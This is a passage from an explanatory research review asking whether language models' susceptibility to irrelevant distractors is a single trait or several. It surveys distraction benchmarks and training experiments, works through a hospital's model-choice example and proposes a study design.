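Su and colleagues also looked for the cause of the trend inside the models, using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one in four. They used six smaller Qwen3 models to measure the perplexity of 131 failed answers from the 235-billion-parameter model and of correct answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

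Failed answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of correct ones in the smallest model, but only 1.30 times in the 32-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are less able to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart.

But every failed answer came from a Qwen3 model, and larger Qwen3 models may predict the wording of these answers well whatever they contain. Comparing the failed answers with correct answers from the same 235-billion-parameter model would remove this problem. The ratio also explains little of the effect of training. When Su and colleagues later trained the 8-billion-parameter model to ignore the notes, its average pass rate rose to 69.3%, above the smallest model's, but its ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, far below the smallest model's 2.24.

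### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason for longer changes its behaviour without changing its parameters. *Lost in the Noise* generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the short and long ones. On clean questions, longer answers were more accurate on Musique, one of the retrieval datasets, and on the simulated shop, but less accurate on the logic and language puzzles and on BBQ, the social bias test. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset and for every model in the experiment.

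A model that is already confused may write more, so this doesn't show that long reasoning causes the errors. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes two set-ups that help separate these explanations. In the natural set-up, models decide how much to write, as in the NoisyBench experiment. In the controlled one, the researchers vary how much reasoning they request. The questions ask for simple counts, such as the number of animals when you have a cat and a dog, but add irrelevant details, such as the probability that the cat weighs 325 grams.

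In both set-ups, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly with little reasoning but only 85–90% with long reasoning, so the extra reasoning itself seems to harm this model's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the question contained five distractors, but only in the natural set-up, so its long answers may have been a symptom of confusion rather than the cause.

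Longer reasoning does not make every kind of distraction worse, however. In tests by de Langis and colleagues, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B did far better than the original on conflicting flanker trials. Su and colleagues tested models on stray instructions and found that reasoning lowered the pass rates of dense Qwen3 models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. Reasoning raised the pass rates of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The smallest of these has 30 billion parameters in total, so total size alone can't explain the difference. Su and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the design from that of scale, because no dense Qwen3 model is as large as the biggest mixture-of-experts models.

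A single change helps on one distraction test and hurts on another, which looks like evidence for separate weaknesses. The flanker result is the weakest part of that evidence, because finding the middle letter is a problem specific to that test. A model may solve it without handling irrelevant material any differently in general.

Giving a model tools had more uniform effects. *Lost in the Noise* gave reasoning models tools such as a search function and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. The tools raised scores on clean questions but lowered them on questions with random documents, random chats or hard negatives. The gap between clean and distracted scores therefore widened for all three distractors. A loss of general capability can't explain this, since clean scores rose.

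The researchers' explanation is that such a set-up encourages models to rely on whatever text they receive, and that an early mistake carries over into later steps. Several performance losses would then have a single cause, as a trait requires. But a model may rely on supplied text more in one set-up than in another without differing from other models in any lasting way.

### Training against distractors

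A search found no study that trained a model on one kind of distractor and tested it on another. The available experiments measure how far the benefits of training carry over within one kind, or within the same mixture of kinds.

#### Irrelevant statements in maths problems

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems from their generator. They compared five training sets: clean problems, problems with light, medium or hard distraction, and a mixture. For a two-step problem, "light" means at most two irrelevant statements and "hard" means five or more. The table shows the percentage of fully correct solutions on new problems with up to 15 reasoning steps, with the difference between the two scores in the last column.

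| Training set | Tested on clean problems | Tested with distractors | Distraction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.95 | 35.91 | 46.04 |
| Light | 67.33 | 64.79 | 2.54 |
| Medium | 69.39 | 65.79 | 3.60 |
| Hard | 82.30 | 77.95 | 4.35 |
| Mixed | 78.09 | 73.23 | 4.86 |

Training on any of the sets that contained distractors eliminated nearly all of the accuracy loss. Yang and colleagues recommend the hard set because it gives the highest accuracy, and they conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety. But their mixture varies only in the number of statements, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model benefits from seeing different kinds of distractor.

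The protection carried over from small amounts of distraction to large ones. On problems with hard distraction, the model with light training solved 60.6%, 6.8 points below its clean score, and the model with hard training solved 76.3%, 6.0 points below its own. The model with light training was worse at the problems in general, but almost as resistant to hard distraction as the other model. On problems with 16 to 22 steps, all the models solved fewer than a fifth of the clean problems on average, too few to show any difference in resistance.

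In the clean-training row, a model that had seen only problems in which every statement matters lost 46 points when tested on problems with irrelevant statements. Including a few such problems in training was enough to prevent this. The large loss therefore looks more like a habit the model picked up from one type of problem than a general weakness, as Shi and colleagues' remark about school exams would suggest. If so, the training changed the part of the loss that is specific to this test. Nobody has checked whether the model trained on clean problems also lost more accuracy to off-topic passages, so a broader effect remains possible.

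#### Misleading additions to multiple-choice questions

Huang and colleagues first told models to focus on the essential parts of the question. Across seven models, these instructions changed accuracy on the distracting questions by −1.3 to +2.6 points. The researchers then collected, from earlier model responses, about 1,200 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They used part of these pairs to train three small models with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose as follows.

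| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 44.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5% | 68.0% |

Huang and colleagues argue that the models learnt to ignore irrelevant material and did not simply gain knowledge. They point out that most answers that were wrong before training stayed wrong afterwards (82.1% for Phi-3.5-mini). This figure must refer to questions without distractors, because if 82.1% of Phi's wrong answers to questions with distractors had stayed wrong, its accuracy on them could not have risen above about 34%. Read this way, the figure supports their argument, since the model's knowledge barely changed while its accuracy on questions with distractors more than tripled.

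The gain may still be narrow, because the training and test questions come from the same collection. Since each distractor points to a particular wrong option, a model could do well by learning to reject the option the added story suggests. That rule would fail on most retrieved passages, where the text often points to the correct option.

#### Stray instructions

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. They used 2,000 new examples, each with the user's instruction and the document in a single message. The pass rate on prompts in this format rose from 54.0% to 66.0%.

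It also rose from 60.0% to 75.5% when the instruction came in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. When the document came in one message and the instruction in a later one, it rose only from 63.4% to 66.3%. Scores on two general tests of instruction-following improved by less than a point each, so the model did not become much better at following instructions in general. The training carried over to new arrangements of the prompt, but the distractors in all three arrangements came from the same pool of notes.

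#### All three NoisyBench distractors at once

*Lost in the Noise* trained three models on a mix of clean questions and questions with random documents, random chats and hard negatives, all from different sources than the benchmark. It compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce an answer and the passage that supports it. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward scores the final answer and its format. The third method adds a reward, called RARE, for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information into a marked part of the reasoning. The table gives the harmonic mean of the 11 scores.

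| Model | Distractor | No training | Supervised | Outcome reward | Outcome reward + RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random document | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chat | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negative | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random document | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chat | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
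| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negative | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random document | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chat | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negative | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The 55.5 seems to be an error, because the harmonic mean of the 11 individual scores is 44.6. With that value, the gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents would be 25%, not 55%.

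RARE raised the scores in all nine rows, and supervised training lowered them in eight. In both Qwen models, the scores under all three distractors rose or fell together with either method. A single trait would produce this pattern, but the experiment can't exclude two other explanations. The training data contained all three kinds of distractor, so the models could have learnt to handle each one separately. RARE also raised scores on clean questions, so some of the gain probably comes from better general capability.

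Qwen3-4B's individual scores point towards general capability. With RARE, its average on the three reasoning datasets rose by 11 points with random documents, 6 with random chats and 10 with hard negatives. On the three retrieval datasets, it changed by 0, 3 and 3 points. The size of the gain thus depended more on the task than on the distractor. The 3-point gain on retrieval with hard negatives is the most informative result, because the model had the most to recover there. In NoisyBench's main results, hard negatives had lowered its scores on those datasets by about 40 points.

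The distilled Llama benefited more on the same test. Before training, hard negatives had lowered its retrieval average by about 38 points, to 18. Training raised that average by 14 points, to 33, and training with the outcome reward alone raised it to 36. Without each trained model's clean scores on the retrieval datasets, we can't tell how much of the gain came from resisting the distractors and how much from better reading.

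## What each answer would mean for robustness testing

The training experiments don't settle the question, but hospitals and software companies need to choose models before it is answered. They have to decide which distractors to test, how many tests to run, and whether to combine the results into one score. These decisions depend on how well the performance loss on one distraction test predicts the loss on another.

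### How often one test gets the order wrong

Suppose an evaluator measures how much accuracy two models lose to irrelevant clauses and wants to know which will lose less to off-topic passages. If the two costs correlate at r across models and are roughly normally distributed, the chance that they put a random pair of models in opposite orders is

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be derived by plotting the difference between the two models on one measure of distractibility against their difference on the other. The two measures rank the models in opposite orders when one difference is positive and the other negative, which happens in two of the plot's four quadrants. Rescaling the plot until the cloud of points is circular turns each of those quadrants into a wedge with an angle of π/2 − arcsin(r). Dividing the combined angle of the two wedges by the full circle's 2π gives the formula.

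| Correlation between the two costs | Chance of opposite orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

Even if two distractibility tests correlate at 0.8, which most researchers would call strong, the model that is more distractible on one test will be less distractible on the other in about one pair of models in five. If the true correlation is 0.8 but noise lowers the first test's reliability to 0.5, that share rises from 20% to 31%.

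These figures are for random pairs of models, and a large gap on the first test is safer to act on. If one model beats another by two standard deviations on the first test, it has a 21% chance of doing worse on the second when the correlation is 0.5, and a 3% chance when the correlation is 0.8.

### What to test under each hypothesis

If distractibility is one trait, an evaluator can run a short test with one convenient distractor and report one score. How well this works depends on the loadings. With the loadings in the table of rival hypotheses, two costs correlate at 0.56 among equally capable models, so ranking models by one cost misorders 31% of pairs on the other. Ranking them by the average cost of three kinds of distractor to predict a fourth lowers this to 27%. Adding more kinds can't bring it below 23%, because part of the fourth cost is specific to that test. A single trait therefore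 justifies a single score only if it accounts for most of each cost.

If there are two traits, such as one for the volume of text and one for competition with the target, a short test can still stand in for other tests of the same trait. Results with repeated filler would help predict results with random Wikipedia passages, but they would rank two equally capable models in the wrong order on hard negatives half the time. The evaluator should report one score for each trait and give most weight to the kinds of distractor the product will encounter.

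If general capability explains everything, a distraction score adds little to an ordinary benchmark. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* draws a similar conclusion about a related property. The researchers gave nine models questions from six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, examples, sampling temperature or stray characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer every time. Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness, and the researchers suggest that measuring robustness may deserve less effort.

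That figure pools easy and hard datasets, so much of it may reflect that any model is consistent on easy questions. The link between accuracy and robustness looks weaker when models are compared on the same task, as someone choosing a model would do. On IMDB film reviews, all the models had accuracy between 95% and 97%, but their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger and smaller versions of gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy and 22 points in robustness.

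The evidence on distractors also suggests that capability is not the whole explanation. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues trained were almost equally good at clean maths problems, but irrelevant statements lowered one model's score by 46 points and the other's by 4. A benchmark of clean problems would not have revealed this difference. The stray instructions that Su and colleagues planted in documents harmed the largest Qwen3 model most, so choosing by size would have been a mistake there.

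If every weakness is separate, no test can stand in for another, and the evaluator has to use the intended product's own tasks and distractors. A buyer could then take a developer's claim that a model is "robust to distraction" as evidence only about the test behind it. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) gives a reason to be wary of such claims even when all the measurements come from one study. It compared how several kinds of input disturbance affected models' behaviour and internal activity. Which disturbance looked worst depended on the measure, and the results did not support one robustness ranking for all model families.

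Until there is better evidence on whether distractibility is one trait or several, reporting a profile of scores across tasks is safer than reporting a single score. The profile wastes some testing time if distractibility is one trait, but an evaluator using a single score can pick the worse model in up to half of all pairs if there are several.

### A choice worked through

Suppose the hospital from the opening example is choosing between Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 to answer questions from retrieved passages. We can use the MultihopRAG scores from *Lost in the Noise*, in percent correct, in place of the hospital's own test results.

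| Model | Clean | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |

If the hospital assumes a single trait and tests only with random documents, it will choose Gemini. But the right choice depends on the passages its search engine returns. Let q be the share of questions that arrive with hard negatives, and suppose that the rest arrive with random documents. The expected accuracies are

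Gemini: 81 − 48q

DeepSeek: 41 + 22.3q

The two models are equally accurate when q is 0.57. To estimate q, the hospital asks a librarian to look through 200 logged searches. In 150 of them, the unhelpful passages are on the right subject, so the estimate is 0.75 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.81). At that value, Gemini would answer 45% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 58%, so the hospital should choose DeepSeek.

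The separate scores also let the hospital estimate the benefit of filtering out look-alike passages. If filtering lowered q to 0.3, Gemini would reach 67%, higher than DeepSeek's score at either value of q. But the automatic prompt-cleaning methods that *Lost in the Noise* tested sometimes discarded information the model needed, so the hospital would have to check that its filter kept the right passages. It would also have to repeat the whole comparison with its own documents.

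### What a single figure hides

Gemini averages 57.0% across the two distracted columns and DeepSeek averages 52.2%, so Gemini looks better. But Gemini loses an average of 27.0 points and DeepSeek loses 17.9, so DeepSeek looks less distractible. Neither average shows that the order of the models reverses between the two kinds of distractor.

NoisyBench scores its three kinds of distractor separately but combines 11 datasets into one harmonic mean for each kind. The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a performance drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". That figure comes from the distilled Llama, and no other model's performance fell by more than 44%.

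Other methods merge kinds of distractor within a single question. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, use distraction to correct a model's confidence in its answers. They add text in one of three styles: an assertion ("Wikipedia claims the answer is…"), a probing question ("Do you think the answer could be…?") or a misleading remark inside the material itself. From the new answers they calculate a reliability score,

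λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε)

where μ measures how often the answer changes, with each change weighted by the model's confidence in its new answer. δ is the shift in average confidence, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Low scores reduce the stated confidence.

The method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 23% to 7%, but this does not show that the three styles measure one weakness, because the formula ignores style. If two models have the same confidence, they get the same μ even if one gives in to two assertions and the other to an assertion and a probe. By the definition used earlier, the assertions are not distractors, because a claim about what Wikipedia says is evidence, though misleading. A low score could therefore mean that a model defers to cited sources or that irrelevant text distracts it.

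An average over questions can also hide harm from a single distractor. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They estimated how often a model gets each question right by sampling 20 answers without the extra text and 20 with it. The table gives results for four of their eight models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Instability is the average size of the change in accuracy per question, ignoring its direction, and all figures are in percentage points.

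| Model | Average change | Instability | Average loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.20 (no reasoning) | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

gpt-5.5 and Grok are equally robust by average change, but Grok loses twice as much as gpt-5.5 on the questions with the largest losses. Choosing the worst tenth of questions after seeing the results would make any noisy model look bad, so Zhang and colleagues estimated how large the last two columns would be from noise alone and subtracted that amount. They describe this as a correction for noise, not an unbiased estimate of the effect.

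The affected questions also differed between models, and the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro. For gpt-5.4, the researchers also tried random tokens, web pages and earlier question-and-answer exchanges. The effects of different kinds of text on individual questions correlated at 0.37 on average on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. These correlations are across questions within one model, so they don't directly show whether some models are more distractible than others. But they suggest that a list of vulnerable questions made with one kind of filler will miss many that another kind affects.

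### Do robustness benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about the property the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Of the benchmark papers, 53.4% offered evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The paper's recommendations include measuring the parts of a complex property separately, controlling for unrelated abilities, reporting uncertainty, and comparing results with those of similar tests.

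NoisyBench and MUDDLE, the long-document benchmark of Luo and colleagues, do unevenly on these criteria.

| Criterion | NoisyBench | MUDDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the parts | Separate scores for three distractors, but one mean for 11 datasets | Separate scores for look-alike and random documents |
| Control for other causes | Each kind of distractor has a different source, so length and style may differ too | Both kinds come from one pool and have similar lengths |
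| Report uncertainty | None in the main table of results | A paired test, significant for one of three models |

MUDDLE is the better controlled of the two. With two documents added, the median prompts were 84 and 86 pages long, and an automatic check removed any look-alike that overlapped too much with the source. But in two of the six comparisons, accuracy was higher with look-alike documents than with random ones. The benchmarks covered seven and three models, too few to show whether the accuracy losses on either one agree with those on other distraction tests.

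Kearns adds a more demanding criterion in the thesis on construct validity, which judges an estimate of capability partly by how well it predicts results on benchmarks that were not used to make it. By this criterion, a distractibility score calculated from three kinds of distractor should predict how much a fourth kind lowers a model's performance, and should predict it better than general capability alone does. No distraction benchmark appears to include this test.

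### A study that could decide the question

#### The tests

The study would use two tasks, maths word problems and questions about a supplied passage, and test each with four kinds of distractor. That gives eight measures of how much a distractor lowers performance, enough to estimate two factors and to separate weaknesses tied to a task from weaknesses tied to a kind of distractor.

Two of the distractors, repeated filler and off-topic passages, would each add the same amount of text, say 8,000 tokens, to a short clean prompt. The other two would leave the length unchanged, so that length varies only where the researchers want to measure its effect. An irrelevant clause on the problem's topic would replace a neutral sentence of the same length. For the conflict test, a glossary would define "dozen" as ten, and the control prompt would define an invented word as ten.

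Each measure of the damage from distractors needs its own clean questions. Researchers should run a pilot and remove questions that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. They should pick all distractors at random, because Kukreja and colleagues found that the measured damage depends on how the distractors are chosen.

#### How many questions and models

Rouder and colleagues estimated that in 24 tasks used with people, the noise in single trials was about eight times as great as the true differences between individuals. In the earlier example, a distractor turned 12% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. If the true drop in accuracy varies across language models with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a test with 270 questions, as in MUDDLE, would measure it with a reliability of about 0.45. A reliability of 0.9 would take about 2,900 questions.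 Some tests will need more questions than others, as *Interference control in working memory* notes for human tasks, so the pilot should set the number for each test.

With that reliability and the loadings assumed earlier, about 33 independent models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between two distraction effects at equal capability. Measuring eight effects in 33 models, with two versions of each question, would take about 1.5 million answers. That is expensive but not unrealistic, since the study of rewordings described above collected about 130,000.

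Finding the models may be harder. CogBattery covered only 23 families, though closed models from other developers would add more. Related models are a poor substitute for new families, because models partly inherit their strengths. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted models' overall scores from their lineage and other models' results, with a correlation of 0.72. The study should therefore use one main model per family. If it includes more, it should follow Hou and colleagues and resample whole families when calculating uncertainty.

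#### Capability and strategy

The study would need ordinary benchmark scores as a measure of capability, ideally calculated both with and without benchmarks that contain superfluous text. It should also record how often each model declines to answer and how long it reasons. *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* found that differences in people's strategy and speed can create or hide a correlation between performance losses on different tasks. Differences in willingness to decline could do the same for language models. MUDDLE's prompt has models reply "Not answerable" if the documents lack the answer, and its scoring marks refusals as wrong. A cautious model that declines whenever a prompt looks messy would lose points on every such test, so its caution would look like distractibility.

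#### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their plan for the main analysis, including the scale for how much distractors lower performance, the measure of capability, the rule for excluding models that score near chance, and the method for counting factors. These choices can change the results. In the NoisyBench scores, one correlation moved from 0.92 to 0.02 when the scale changed. Log-odds would be a reasonable main scale, with percentage points reported alongside.

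The analysis should also include the prediction test suggested by Kearns's criterion. For each family, the researchers would predict how much one kind of distractor lowers performance, first from capability alone and then from capability plus the performance losses from the other three kinds. If adding those losses doesn't reduce the prediction error, a distractibility score won't help in choosing a model, however many factors the software finds.

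#### Training

The study would end with the training experiment outlined earlier, which trains one copy of a model on each kind of distractor and a fifth copy on only clean questions. The researchers would repeat it on several open models from different families. The table gives the result that would support each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Costs among models of equal capability | Effect of training on one kind of distractor |
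|---|---|---|
| One trait | All pairs correlate positively, with one factor | Costs fall for all four kinds |
| Two traits | Filler correlates with off-topic passages, and clauses with conflicting words, but not across these groups | Costs fall for both kinds in the same group |
| Capability alone | No correlations, although the raw costs correlate | Costs fall no more than after clean training |
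| Separate weaknesses | No correlations, and none between the raw costs | The cost falls only for the trained kind |

The middle column alone can't settle the question. With 33 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.35 to 0.35, so a weak trait could easily look like no trait. If the correlations were near zero, the training results would matter more. Intermediate correlations would most naturally suggest a broad trait with narrower weaknesses beneath it.

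### Are averages useful anyway?

A benchmark designer could object that an average is worth reporting whether or not distractibility is a single trait. A consumer price index combines rent, bread and bus fares, though nobody supposes that one hidden property drives all three prices. Buyers often don't know which distractors their product will meet, and one figure is easier to use than eight. Bean and colleagues accept that combining several measures of a concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

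The objection is right that an average doesn't need an underlying trait, but it does need weights. The weights in a price index come from household spending, whereas a robustness average usually weights each kind of distractor equally because that is simplest. For the hospital, equal weights would have favoured Gemini, while the weights from its own search log favoured DeepSeek. Without an underlying trait, an average also describes only the distractors that went into it, so it gives no reason to expect models to rank the same way on a new kind.

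Benchmark designers can address most of the objection by publishing the performance drop for each type of distractor, with its uncertainty, next to the average. They already have to calculate these drops to get the average, and a buyer who knows the product's own mix of distractors can weight them to match.
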